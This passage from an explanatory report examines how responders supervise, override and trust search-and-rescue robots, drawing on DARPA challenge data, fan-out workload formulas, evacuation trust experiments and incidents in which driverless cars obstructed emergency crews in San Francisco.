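A list of overrides also omits the times a supervisor rightly left a robot alone. Without counting those times, one cannot tell a supervisor with good judgement from one who intervenes constantly and is sometimes right. An override that helps a robot can also harm people. For example, an operator could successfully guide one robot through a doorway while a survivor report from another goes unread.

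### When waiting is good judgement

In a hypothetical case, a robot stops against a wall and its supervisor sends a new waypoint after 25 seconds. The log would show the same late override whether the supervisor noticed the stop at once and gave the robot time to replan, or spent 20 seconds looking at another part of the screen.

Participants in the simulator study gave explanations of both kinds. One person with intermediate experience deliberately waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes freed itself in that time. A novice admitted they could have acted sooner. An experienced user thought the robot might have chosen a more efficient task by itself if they had been more patient. But participants gave these reasons afterwards, when it is easy to describe a moment of inattention as a decision to wait.

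To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know when the supervisor first noticed the problem. Eye tracking could show when the supervisor looked at the stopped robot, but not whether they understood what was wrong. Researchers could also pause some simulated missions and ask the supervisor whether the robot is stuck and whether it will get out by itself. A supervisor who has a good reason to wait should be able to answer both questions. The pauses would probably make supervisors more attentive, so researchers would also need to run missions without pauses for comparison.

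They would also need to know how often the robot recovers from that kind of stop. Waiting 25 seconds is reasonable if the robot usually frees itself within 20, but wastes time if it never does, even if the supervisor was watching closely. A good test would include stops that look alike at first but end differently, and would record what else the supervisor was doing.

Robinson and colleagues may already have some useful data. They recorded the operators' screens and voices but did not analyse what the operators said during the runs. If an operator remarked that a robot was stuck and took over a minute later, the delay was probably deliberate. Silence would be weaker evidence, because the operators did not have to talk.

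The right waiting time also depends on who is near the robot. Giving it another 20 seconds does very little harm in an empty tunnel. In the stairwell example, the operator should first make sure that the two firefighters are out of its way.

### Should the robot ask for help?

Robots that ask for help could reduce how much people have to watch them. In the simulator study, 25 of the 27 participants said they would help if a robot asked, and the other two had no preference. Most also preferred the robot to initiate by asking. The researchers report that this preference was particularly strong among novices, but the effect of expertise was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence for their suggestion that robots should adapt their requests to each person's expertise.

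The simulated robot never asked anyone for help, so the answers show only what people thought they would like. They might feel differently after repeated unnecessary requests in a short time. A fair test would compare people supervising the same robot with and without requests, and count both missed problems and interruptions.

One of the operators in Brisbane wanted something similar because, when a robot had a motor fault, they found out only by checking on it and seeing that it had not moved. An alert would have let them respond sooner. An alert would also suit the case of the robot that got through the narrowed passage and then had no further task, because software can easily detect an empty task list.

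A robot's requests for help would be much less useful when its software does not detect a problem. In the third simulated tunnel, the robot was moving normally and following its own plan when it took the wrong branch, so it would not have requested help. A supervisor who had learnt to wait for requests might miss such an error even more often than the participants did.

The CSIRO team had already faced a similar problem with reports of objects. It accepted many false alarms from its detectors to avoid missing too many objects, but sending every detection to the operator would have been overwhelming. For the 2021 final, the team added software on the robots that tracked detections and greatly reduced the number of reports. Robots would need to limit their requests for help too. If each request also included what had gone wrong and what the robot would do if nobody answered, the operator could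 decide whether it was worth leaving another task.

### Robots since 2022

Both studies used software from the same team. The simulator study came out in January 2026, but it ran the algorithms that CSIRO had used in the Subterranean Challenge, so its findings about people are new even though the robot software is rather old.

DARPA's later Triage Challenge was more demanding. Robots had to find casualties in mock disasters and judge who needed treatment first. According to *DARPA Triage Challenge* (Pamplin, 2026), autonomy was optional at the first event in 2024, preferred in 2025 and required at the finals in November 2026. The number of robots a team could use also rose from five to ten.

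People still had a role in the finals. Teams first had to pass a series of tests at full autonomy. In the next stage, medics entered five minutes after the robots, looked at the information the robots had sent and could interact with them. DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* explains that teams earned a 15-point bonus in this stage if their robots operated autonomously for at least 60% of the scenario, so a team could direct its robots for up to 40% of it and still receive the bonus. In 2022, the CSIRO robots spent 82% of their time in either directed or full autonomy, which would have met that threshold if directed autonomy counted.

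Violante (2026) reports in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* that the University of Maryland's RoboScout team won the $1.5 million grand prize with custom-built drones and three robot dogs. The final simulated a tornado at an outdoor market, with 54 casualties, some trapped in collapsed buildings and basements. The search was harder and more realistic than the one for 16 objects on the Brisbane course. But the win does not show how often the team overrode its robots, or whether it would have done better by leaving them alone.

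Research from the competition shows mixed reliability. In *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025), robots assessed casualties for up to 30 minutes without human intervention. They ran stably in two of the three scenarios, and technical problems limited the data from the third. The tests in *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026) included 20 casualties, rough ground, fog and dust. Working in those conditions is an advance, though DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) prioritized better detection of injuries rather than new robots.

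That emphasis also changes what people may need to override. In Brisbane, operators mostly corrected where robots went. A medic may have to decide whether to ignore a robot's judgement that one casualty is less urgent than another, which is much harder to check from a map. US Army medics worked alongside four teams' robots in a 2025 trial that the University of Maryland's *UMD's Team RoboScout Delivers Again* describes as the first of its kind, so researchers have had little time to study such decisions.

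Emergency services may not be using this level of autonomy yet. Newsroom America's *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (October 2026) described an assessment in Texas of a robot dog that responders move remotely into dangerous areas. The Brisbane results involve more autonomy than crews with such a robot have now, but they probably underestimate what the Triage Challenge teams' robots can do alone. As software improves, fewer overrides should be necessary, so people who keep intervening at the old rate would interrupt more good work. None of these newer accounts compares the same mission with and without human input, so the six pairs of runs from 2022 remain the most direct evidence on whether overrides help.

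## How many robots can one person follow?

How many robots one person can follow depends on how long they can leave each robot alone and how long they spend on it when they return. The operators in Brisbane usually had only three robots each but still left some reports unread for minutes. Teams in the Triage Challenge finals could use ten robots.

### The fan-out formula

A robot's neglect time is how long a person can ignore it before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Its interaction time is how long they must then spend on it before they can leave it again, including time spent finding it on the map, working out what has happened and giving commands. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* proposed a related measure, fan-out, which estimates how many robots one person can keep working effectively.

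Suppose all the robots are alike. When a person finishes with one robot, they are free until its neglect time runs out. They can spend that time on other robots, each of which needs one interaction time. Dividing neglect time by interaction time gives the number of other robots they can fit in, and the first robot makes one more:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If each robot can search alone for four minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can run five robots. In rubble, the robots might get stuck after only 90 seconds, and the person might need 90 seconds to remember what each robot was doing and free it. One person can then run only two. The shorter time searching alone would by itself have reduced the number to 2.5, and the longer time needing attention would by itself have reduced it to about 3.7.

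If all five robots stayed in the rubble, they would spend most of their time waiting for the operator. The operator would take seven and a half minutes to attend to each robot once. In that time, each robot would work alone for 90 seconds, get 90 seconds of attention and wait for four and a half minutes.

### When robots fail together

Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, point out that the usual model assumes ideal conditions, in which the person attends to one robot after another and no false alarms waste their time. The person must also know when a robot needs help, and the drone that recorded nothing at Hurricane Ian would have seemed to need none.

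A person running as many robots as the formula allows has no spare time, so the schedule works only if the robots need help one at a time. In the five-robot example, if a shared radio relay fails and all five stop at once, the last robot waits four minutes for attention, and together the robots lose ten minutes of work. The average neglect and interaction times could be the same as before, in which case the formula would still give five.

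Even unrelated failures cause queues. If both times vary randomly around the same averages and are exponentially distributed, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of about 75 seconds, even though the person is idle a fifth of the time. Shared causes of failure make the queue worse, and they are common in disasters. They include smoke, lost satellite signals and software bugs like the one that tilted the cameras at Ian.

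An operator's average workload can therefore look manageable even if too many robots sometimes need help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots learning to handle objects such as a test tube or a brush would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task. The researchers extrapolated this from tests with one robot, and they warn that it doesn't show how many alerts could arrive at once or how long robots could be left waiting. A rescue team choosing a fleet size also needs to know how long its robots can safely wait.

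Measured fan-outs vary widely. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan, meaning each robot took up about 43% of the person's time, and 1.66 for one that could not, or about 60%. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes earlier search experiments with simulated robots, in which adding more than about eight brought diminishing returns. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites work in which one person commanded eight to twelve robots.

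These numbers are compatible because they come from different robots and tasks. The display matters too. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, treat both the interface and the robot's autonomy as determining how much free time a person has for other robots. Sending one command to a whole group also helps, because it spreads the interaction time over several robots.

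### Why a safe crew can be larger

Murphy and Burke's rule for a safe human-robot ratio is based on the jobs people have to do. As researchers usually state it, a mission needs one person for each vehicle, one for each payload (equipment that someone has to use, such as a camera) and one more for safety. A drone with one camera therefore needs three people, which matches Murphy's advice for flights near damaged buildings. Five robots with one payload each would need 11 people, while the first fan-out example needed only one.

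Murphy and Burke use the rule as a starting point. They then look at what each person needs to see, and use that to decide which jobs one person can safely combine and which ones software can do.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the robots are used for. Murphy and Burke note that many missions use a robot to let people look at a distant place in real time. Someone has to watch the picture throughout, so the neglect time is close to zero and the fan-out is about one. Better navigation would not change this, but software that reliably recognised victims might. In an interview with Uncrewed Systems Technology (2025), Murphy recalled that her team first assumed its robots would all be autonomous, but found that operations had to be co-operative.

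Fan-out also leaves out the safety officer, because it measures how well the robots work, not the danger they might pose to people nearby. Some jobs, such as driving the robot and handling its tether at the World Trade Center, have to happen at the same moment, so one person cannot take turns at them. The weakness of Murphy and Burke's rule is that it gives the same starting number for a robot that needs constant steering and one that explores by itself, a difference that matters to a commander with few people to spare.

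### One supervisor underground

DARPA's Subterranean Challenge allowed only one person per team, the human supervisor, to control the robots or see their data during a run. In the 2021 final, four other people could prepare the robots at the entrance, so even these teams needed five people on site.

Team MARBLE, from the University of Colorado Boulder, found 18 of the 40 objects and came third. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) gives a timeline of its one-hour final run. The team used only four robots because more could have left the supervisor less able to deal with problems. The supervisor spent 35 to 75 seconds driving each robot into the course and later took direct control five times.

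| Time into the run | What the supervisor wanted | Time spent driving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:02 | Get a robot into a narrow cave passage | 4 min | Led to two finds |
| 21:54 | Get a robot through fog in a tunnel | 9 min 58 s | Led to six finds |
| 35:04 | Stop a robot leaving the course | 24 s | Probably unnecessary |
| 39:24 | Walk a robot down some stairs | 3 min 20 s | Failed because the radio link kept dropping |
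| 49:40 | Stop a robot leaving the course | 21 s | Probably unnecessary |

(One of the paper's tables swaps the numbers of finds for the first two interventions, but the text repeatedly credits the drive through the fog with six.)

These interventions took 18 minutes, and the launches took another three. The four robots worked in the course for about 176 minutes in total. If driving were the only interaction that counted, one person could apparently have run about eight such robots.

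The supervisor could not keep up with all the information from four robots. Biggie and colleagues report that the supervisor missed three objects because of the workload, even though the robots had sent back information about them. The robots' software had sent 21 reports of visible objects, of which ten were false alarms and five were repeats. Because the software also missed some objects, the supervisor had to watch live video too. The supervisor found four objects that way, and a fifth in old images near the end of the run.

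The drive through the fog was worth it for the six finds, but the supervisor scored only one point during those ten minutes. None of the three missed objects would have caused a robot to stop or ask for help. A fan-out based on how well the robots keep moving would not show this kind of overload, which could cause a supervisor to miss a casualty at a real disaster.

### The winning team's new display

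Team CERBERUS and the CSIRO team tied at 23 objects in the final, and CERBERUS won on a tiebreak. Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues (2022) write in *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* that operator errors made up a significant fraction of the mistakes in earlier rounds. They blame the pressure, too little practice in unknown places and having to control robots from several computers.

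For the final, the team moved everything to one computer with two screens. One screen showed a shared map, each robot's last known position and activity, and a list of new finds. The supervisor used the other to select a robot and give it a task. Only the selected robot sent video, which saved radio capacity and let the supervisor concentrate on one picture.

Switching between robots was still slow. The supervisor often had to request the selected robot's map or sensor data and wait, sometimes for several seconds, before choosing its next destination. This adds to the interaction time at every switch, even if the robot is working perfectly. Tranzatto and colleagues consider this delay the supervisor's main limitation and recommend combining the two displays.

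A badly chosen setting then made the workload worse. The team had set its gas detectors to respond at half the concentration DARPA specified, hoping to notice leaks from further away. One robot sent 30 gas reports in about five minutes, many of them updates to the estimated position of a leak. The supervisor had to check these along with the other finds in the queue while also directing the robots. The team scored no points between minutes 15 and 33. A single entry for each leak, updated as new estimates arrived, would have been much easier to handle.

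The team could partly choose its robots' neglect times. The supervisor let robots explore out of radio range for 5 to 13 minutes, and they then needed about as long to return. Tranzatto and colleagues think these short trips worked better than long ones because the robots reported finds sooner and the supervisor could redirect them. The short trips also meant more work for the supervisor, who deployed only three of the eight available radio relays, partly because of overload.

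An obstacle blocked one out-of-range robot as it tried to retrace its path, and only the supervisor could cancel that attempt. With no radio link, the supervisor did not realise that the robot was still working but stuck, so it stayed there for the rest of the run. Another robot got stuck in much the same way within radio range, and the supervisor was able to send it elsewhere.

The four walking robots operated for only about half the time they spent in the course. Blocked paths account for some of the remaining time, so it does not measure how long the robots waited for the supervisor. But this suggests that the number of robots on the map was a poor guide to how much searching they were doing.

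### An assistant that schedules the supervisor

Team CoSTAR, led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, tried to reduce the supervisor's work with an assistant program called Copilot. *NeBula* (2021), the team's description of its whole system, explains that Copilot treats the supervisor as another member of the robot team and schedules that person's tasks along with the robots'. Before Copilot, supervisors were so busy remembering tasks that they had trouble overseeing the mission.

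*Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes a team in which a crew member with a paper checklist used to tell the supervisor what to do next. When the limit on people in the staging area fell from ten to five, including the supervisor, the team wanted software to take over the crew member's job. With the first version, the supervisor didn't have to remember the checklist but still had to start most tasks, do parts of them by hand and confirm that they had worked.

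The version of Copilot used in the 2021 final took over more of the supervisor's work. Once the supervisor had chosen the robots, Copilot generated the tasks and put them in order. Setting up and launching four robots involved about 60 tasks. Copilot revised the plan every second or two, started automated tasks, checked the results and retried failures. If a task still failed, it alerted the supervisor, who could investigate or order another try. The supervisor also made the final decision on whether each robot should enter the course.

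Supervisors had to trust Copilot with decisions they could have made themselves, and trust that a robot with no urgent task on the screen did not need their attention. Kaufmann and colleagues, who developed the system, had the impression that this trust grew after they put each robot's tasks next to its status readings, but they did not measure whether it was justified. If Copilot failed to detect a problem, it would not create a task for it. The new display also left out the robots' maps of nearby hazards, so in the final the supervisor sometimes had to open an older program to see them.

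In the 2020 round, the team needed more than five and a half minutes to launch each robot. In one preliminary run in 2021, it launched six robots in 5 minutes 31 seconds. These times are weak evidence that Copilot itself sped up launches, because the team had also redesigned the interface, and MARBLE's supervisor, after extensive practice, launched robots about as quickly without Copilot.

The redesign also aimed to cut the time for checking a detection from about 90 seconds to 15. The team used the time saved to let through less certain detections, so the supervisor could check nearly six times as many without spending more time overall. This probably made it easier to catch objects that the software was unsure about, but it did not reduce the supervisor's workload.

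CoSTAR tested up to 11 robots at once and preferred six, mainly because more would have overloaded the radio links. It came fifth in the final with 13 objects, after several robots had failed. Robots have improved since 2021, which should lengthen their neglect times. But a larger fleet would send more reports, and someone has to check the doubtful ones.

### Five, ten and fifteen drones

More recent evidence comes from simulated building inspections, where mistakes are much less serious than in a rescue. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) asked six experienced drone pilots to supervise fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones, sizes based partly on fan-out theory. The pilots wore headsets that showed a miniature 3D city with the drones in it. In each seven-minute mission, the researchers paused the simulation three times, hid the display and asked the pilots what the drones were doing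 and what would happen next.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload out of 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered by the fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |

A fleet of ten drones covered almost twice as much as a fleet of five, but the pilots knew much less about the drones' status. Measuring only the amount of work done would not have revealed this problem. Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise between five and ten drones while maintaining awareness. Their scores suggest that the safer number is nearer five, although six pilots are too few to set a firm limit.

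Output per drone may have been lower with 15 drones partly because there were too few points to inspect, and not only because of the pilots. The fleet covered 482 of the 532 points, so few were left.

The pilots also worked differently with more drones. One rerouted drones to finish the smaller buildings first when flying five, but concentrated on keeping them safe when flying 15. Another said that in the real world "five will be comfortable, 10 will be pushing it". The simulation was forgiving in one important way, because drones the pilot was not controlling could avoid each other or hold their position when something went wrong. Over a disaster scene, a drone waiting for help would use up its battery.

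Two pilots suggested grouping the drones by building, so that they could follow a few groups instead of 15 machines. That could work for search areas too, but the display would have to show when one drone in a group had stopped, because the progress of the others could hide the stoppage.

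## Do responders trust robots more or less than they should?

Trust is calibrated when responders rely on a robot as much as its reliability in that situation justifies. Suppose a robot that checks corridors for casualties is right 95% of the time in clear air and 60% of the time in smoke. A firefighter who accepts every "empty" result trusts it too much in smoke, and one who rechecks every corridor trusts it too little in clear air. How much to rely on the robot also depends on the consequences of a mistake. Even in smoke, its results could help a crew decide which corridor to search first, but it would be reckless to skip a corridor because the robot reported it empty.

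Researchers can ask people whether they trust a robot (stated trust) or watch whether they follow it, leave it alone or take over (observed reliance). *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) measured both in a virtual maze where people chose whether to use a guide robot. The two measures agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.745. They can still differ, because someone may follow a robot out of curiosity without trusting it, or say they trust it to be polite.

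### A staged fire at Georgia Tech

The best-known evidence of too much trust comes from a Georgia Tech experiment reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016). A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a hidden researcher controlled it. For some volunteers, the robot went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one.

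The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit in red. Its arms pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had seen it guide them badly a few minutes earlier.

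Others among the 42 volunteers saw more obvious failures. Sometimes the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down, yet people still followed its directions in the fire. The robot pointed six volunteers to a dark room partly blocked by furniture. Gizmodo reports that two squeezed past a couch and went in, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the emergency exit. All six said afterwards that they wouldn't trust the robot again.

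Following the robot in the main experiment may have been reasonable. The robot pointed to a real exit, there was smoke in the hallway, and a robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting room might still have the right fire exits in its program. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust because the volunteers could see something was wrong at the time, but only six people faced that choice, and two went in.

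None of these results come from responders. Most of the volunteers were college students, alone in a building they had just entered, with no training for the situation, nobody to ask and no way to control the robot. A firefighter has a radio, a crew and usually a way to reach the operator. Firefighters also have to decide whether to believe what a robot has found more often than whether to follow it out. The experiment therefore cannot show how often responders would make the same choice.

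### Later evacuation experiments

People also followed robots readily in a later experiment with an unannounced smoke alarm. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, tested 112 people and found that 95.28% followed the guidance to a more distant, less familiar exit. (That percentage fits 101 of 106 people, so it probably leaves out a few participants.) *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2023) describes the basic procedure, in which a robot led each person to a cubicle before the alarm, and mentions no deliberate mistakes on the way. The result supports the finding that people will follow a robot in an apparent fire, but not the more worrying finding that they will do so after seeing it fail.

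People were much less willing to follow robots in a virtual version. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports what share followed when one robot led them all the way to the exit and when several stationary robots pointed the way.

| What the person had seen | Followed a robot that led the way | Followed robots that pointed |
|---|---|---|
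| No mistake and no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| An earlier mistake by the robot | 60% | 19% |
| A crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| An earlier mistake and a crowd | Under 12% | 3% |

The 2023 physical experiment also used both kinds of guidance, and so few people refused overall that far more than 27% almost certainly followed the pointing robots. Wagner acknowledges that attempts to confirm virtual results with physical robots have had mixed success, and that people's movements often conflict with their own accounts of what they did.

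*The Development of Overtrust* (2021) suggests that people may rely on a faulty robot more when they feel in danger, perhaps because they want to hand over responsibility. That could explain the gap, but so could the setting. A volunteer in a university building may assume that the researchers' robot is part of the task and that they are supposed to follow it.

In a real evacuation, fewer than 95% of people might follow a robot, because a crowd could draw them away. In the virtual test, a crowd running the other way made people less likely to follow the robot, and had a larger effect than an earlier mistake by the robot. Wagner cites another group's physical experiment, in which a robot got only about 12% of evacuees to follow its guidance.

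*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that people in a simulated evacuation were more likely to follow a robot against the crowd if it explained its directions. An explanation can therefore make people rely on a robot more, even if its directions are no better.

People may lose trust only after failures they can recognise. In the virtual maze, stated trust fell by 53% when the robot took a long, roundabout route or stopped in a corner with no exit. But Robinette, Howard and Wagner had tried other failures in a pilot study and dropped them. Some people spent more than 15 minutes following a robot that searched everywhere except the exit. Others didn't understand that a robot had failed when it repeatedly drove into a wall. The drop in trust was therefore measured for failures chosen partly because people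 would notice them, and it is weak evidence about silent failures, such as the unrecorded flight at Hurricane Ian.

### Managers who leave robots unused

There is less evidence that responders trust robots too little. Murphy writes that she and her colleagues have seen managers hesitate to use robots in emergencies and other unusual events, but she doesn't say how many times this happened or how many missions robots could have improved.

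She argues that this caution is often misplaced. If an agency already uses a robot for the same mission in similar surroundings, with trained and rested operators in good conditions, she sees no reason to expect more errors or worse ones. She adds that losing a drone over a lava field matters little if people are evacuated safely.

The argument depends on conditions that often don't hold in an emergency. According to Murphy, emergencies always reduce operators' mental capacity, and robots often have to do something new. A manager who expects a tired crew to make more errors may be judging the robot's reliability correctly. Hesitation is a mistake only if the robot would probably still do more good than harm, and Murphy's observation alone doesn't show that.

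Managers may also hesitate because they don't know what the robot can do. This seems to have happened during the flood at Erftstadt, where the mission commander couldn't tell whether a robot would help or get in the way. Distrust and unfamiliarity both keep robots from being used, but a demonstration is much more likely to fix unfamiliarity.

In August 2025, responders from six US states spent four days trying three ground robots in a mock chemical spill, a rubble pile and a medical emergency. DHS Science and Technology Directorate's *Inside look* describes the tests and states that agencies are increasingly using such robots, though it gives no figures. The responders rated the robots' capability, usability and ease of deployment to help agencies decide what to buy. High ratings would not show whether a commander would send a robot into a real collapse or believe what it found there.

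### Imaginary ambulances in Himeji

In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) surveyed 34 working staff at one fire station in Himeji, Japan, and asked them directly about trust. The staff imagined a near future in which autonomous vehicles were common and they crewed a self-driving ambulance.

Their trust in autonomous vehicles in general averaged 3.3 on a seven-point scale. When they imagined emergency rather than ordinary driving, they trusted the ambulance less, were less willing to ride in it, felt more anxious and thought automation would do less for safety. They were more positive about its potential to reduce their workload, rating it 4.5.

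One station is a narrow sample, and the ambulances were hypothetical. Only one of the 34 respondents had used a highly automated driving service. The questionnaire always asked about ordinary driving before emergency driving, which may have encouraged people to change their answer.

A survey about an imaginary ambulance cannot show that staff trust it too little, because there is no crash rate to compare with their ratings. Ten of the staff mentioned the difficulties of emergency driving, such as unpredictable road users and the need for human judgement. If software handled those difficulties less well than ordinary traffic, lower trust would be justified.

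Concern about blame may also affect willingness to use automated vehicles. When asked who would be most responsible for a crash, 21 people chose the onboard crew for ordinary driving and 19 chose them for emergency driving, although the crew would not have to steer or use the pedals. One person ruled out using automated driving at all if drivers might be blamed for crashes that happened while the software was in control. Someone could refuse for that reason and still believe the vehicle drives well, so refusal to ride is an imperfect measure of trust in its driving.

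### Robots that state their own confidence

Software can estimate a robot's chance of success and show it to the operator, who could then rely on the robot more for some tasks than others. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested this with 155 people recruited online. Participants had to get a simulated robot across a grid, and could drive it themselves or switch to automatic control at any time. Driving into a crater ended the task, and debris pushed the robot off course only when it was under automatic control.

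Before each task, the software simulated the trip 100 times. In each simulation, the robot lost one point per move, gained 100 for reaching the goal and lost 100 for falling into a crater. The software then compared the scores above zero with those below, by size as well as number. It displayed the result as the robot's confidence in reaching the goal, using one of five labels from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants saw these labels and others saw labels picked at random. All participants also did some tasks without a label.

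Participants failed significantly less often with the real labels than with no labels. They drove more themselves when the label was "bad" or "very bad", and left more to the robot when the label was better. They also abandoned more tasks when they had a label, which may have prevented some failures.

The real labels slightly raised how much people said they trusted the robot, but the increase was not statistically significant. Good driving by the robot raised it by about one standard deviation. A study that used only trust questionnaires would have missed most of the labels' effect on what people did.

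When the labels were random, Conlon and colleagues found that participants tended to follow them whether or not they were accurate. Their reliance therefore matched the robot's reliability only when the software had estimated it correctly. An incorrect "very good" label could be worse than no label, because it gives the operator a reason to stop watching.

Some participants still used automatic control after a poor label. The payment scheme encouraged this, so it may not show overtrust. Each person started a task with five bonus points and lost a tenth of a point for every move they drove themselves. Driving the full length of the grid would have lost them about three points, the same as giving up. A participant might reasonably have taken a chance on a doubtful robot, but a commander with a casualty waiting should be much slower to do so.

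Novices may ignore such warnings altogether. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* attributes this finding to a later paper by Conlon and colleagues, *'I'm Confident This Will End Poorly'* (2022), but gives no numbers. The 2022 abstract doesn't mention novices, and reports that the robot's self-assessment helped operators see when to rely on it. Both could be true if operators improved on average while some novices ignored the warnings. The claim about novices also fits the simulator study, in which they were about as confident as experienced users but intervened less effectively. Still, the claim is weak evidence of how often a new operator would ignore a warning.

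The software would also have much less information at a disaster. In the experiment, it could simulate each task before the robot set off, but nobody has an accurate model of a building that has just collapsed. Conlon and colleagues warn that an estimate made at the start can soon go out of date on a longer or more complex task. A robot that entered a clear corridor with "good" confidence would need a new estimate when smoke reached the corridor.

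### Two kinds of misplaced trust

The evacuation experiments and the evidence of reluctance are compatible. The volunteers in the experiments were untrained, had seconds to decide and had a robot in front of them. Murphy's managers had to decide whether to use a robot at all, and the Himeji staff had time to think about a hypothetical ambulance. A firefighter who gave that ambulance two out of seven might still follow a robot through smoke if it seemed to be the only source of directions.

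Responders' and operators' actual use of robots is more useful evidence than either, and it includes cases of both too much trust and too little. Pilots at Hurricane Ian went home without the images they had been sent to collect because they had not checked the recording. The operators in the cave who distrusted the software took over and rolled their robots over. An agency could easily make both mistakes in one day by hesitating for hours to launch a drone and then accepting its results unchecked.

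The pilots at Hurricane Ian were right to trust their drones to follow the planned route. Their only mistake was to assume that the cameras were working too. One overall trust rating would hide that difference. A commander needs to know which parts of a robot's job have gone wrong before, and in what conditions.

Watching a robot work can teach people how much to trust it, but it can also simply make them more trusting, as it did for the operators Robinson and colleagues interviewed. Drills should therefore include failures that are hard to see, such as a camera that has stopped recording or a map with a missing room. Instructors could then compare what each crew accepted with what the robot got right. None of these studies has made that comparison with responders.

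## What happens when responders meet a robot that nobody on the scene commands?

A driverless taxi can turn up at a fire because its route passes there. No commander asked for it, and the only person who can redirect it may be thousands of miles away. Responders in San Francisco have dealt with such cars since at least 2022, and responders in Austin, Texas, since 2023. Most of the cars belonged to Waymo, a sister company of Google, or its rival Cruise.

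These cars drive themselves, but when the software cannot determine what to do, it can contact a remote assistant employed by the company. The assistant is a kind of supervisor whom people on the street cannot see. A firefighter standing in front of the car often cannot tell whether it has detected the hose on the road, whether it is about to move or whether anyone at the company is listening.

### Flares and a broken window in San Francisco

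In June 2022, the San Francisco Fire Department reported that an engine crew and a police officer directing traffic saw an unoccupied car drive hazardously. The car did not harm the department's staff or property, but someone who handled the report called the incident "another Cruise mishap" and predicted that the cars would hurt someone.

By early 2023, crews were using force to stop driverless cars. Ionescu (2023) reports in *San Francisco Officials Detail Self-Driving Car 'Mayhem' in Letter to State* that firefighters smashed the window of a driverless Cruise car that had driven into an active fire scene. A crew can't know beforehand whether breaking a window will stop the car.

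That February, a driverless car approached a large fire near Golden Gate Park as police were closing off the area. In body-camera footage quoted in *Why police and firefighters in San Francisco are complaining about driverless cars* (Kerr, 2023), an officer tells the car to go back, then decides to "pop a flare so it doesn't move and run over the water line".

The flare was a sensible choice, but it could work only if the car's software recognised it. In a July 2026 letter to developers, the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), listed flares among the things driverless cars had failed to recognise and respond to, along with flashing lights, smoke, fire and traffic cones. A car stationary behind a flare may therefore have stopped for another reason, and could set off again when that reason disappears.

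In August 2023, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire truck. Cruise said the car had entered the junction on a green light and the truck had struck it (Fortune, 2023). An ambulance took away the passenger, whose injuries Cruise believed were not severe. The fire truck was out of its lane, but Fortune considered that little excuse because emergency vehicles may break normal traffic rules on the way to a call. The truck's driver could only guess whether the car had detected the truck, and had no time to ask anyone.

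One fire official told Mission Local that the companies' staff had made every effort to be good partners, "but they do not have a good product".

### A grass fire and a citywide blackout

On 30 August 2025, a grass fire closed Interstate 280 south of San Francisco in both directions. Highway patrol officers escorted stranded southbound drivers the wrong way back to an exit. According to the Mountain View Voice, a Waymo with one passenger in the back seat at first tried to keep driving south, and an officer had to take over. Senator Cortese's office says in *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor* that it took the officer about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it.

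A human driver would understand that the officers' directions overrode the normal rule against driving the wrong way. The car may have been following that rule correctly, but the officers saw it heading back towards a fire.

The largest test came on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that more than 1,500 Waymos stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

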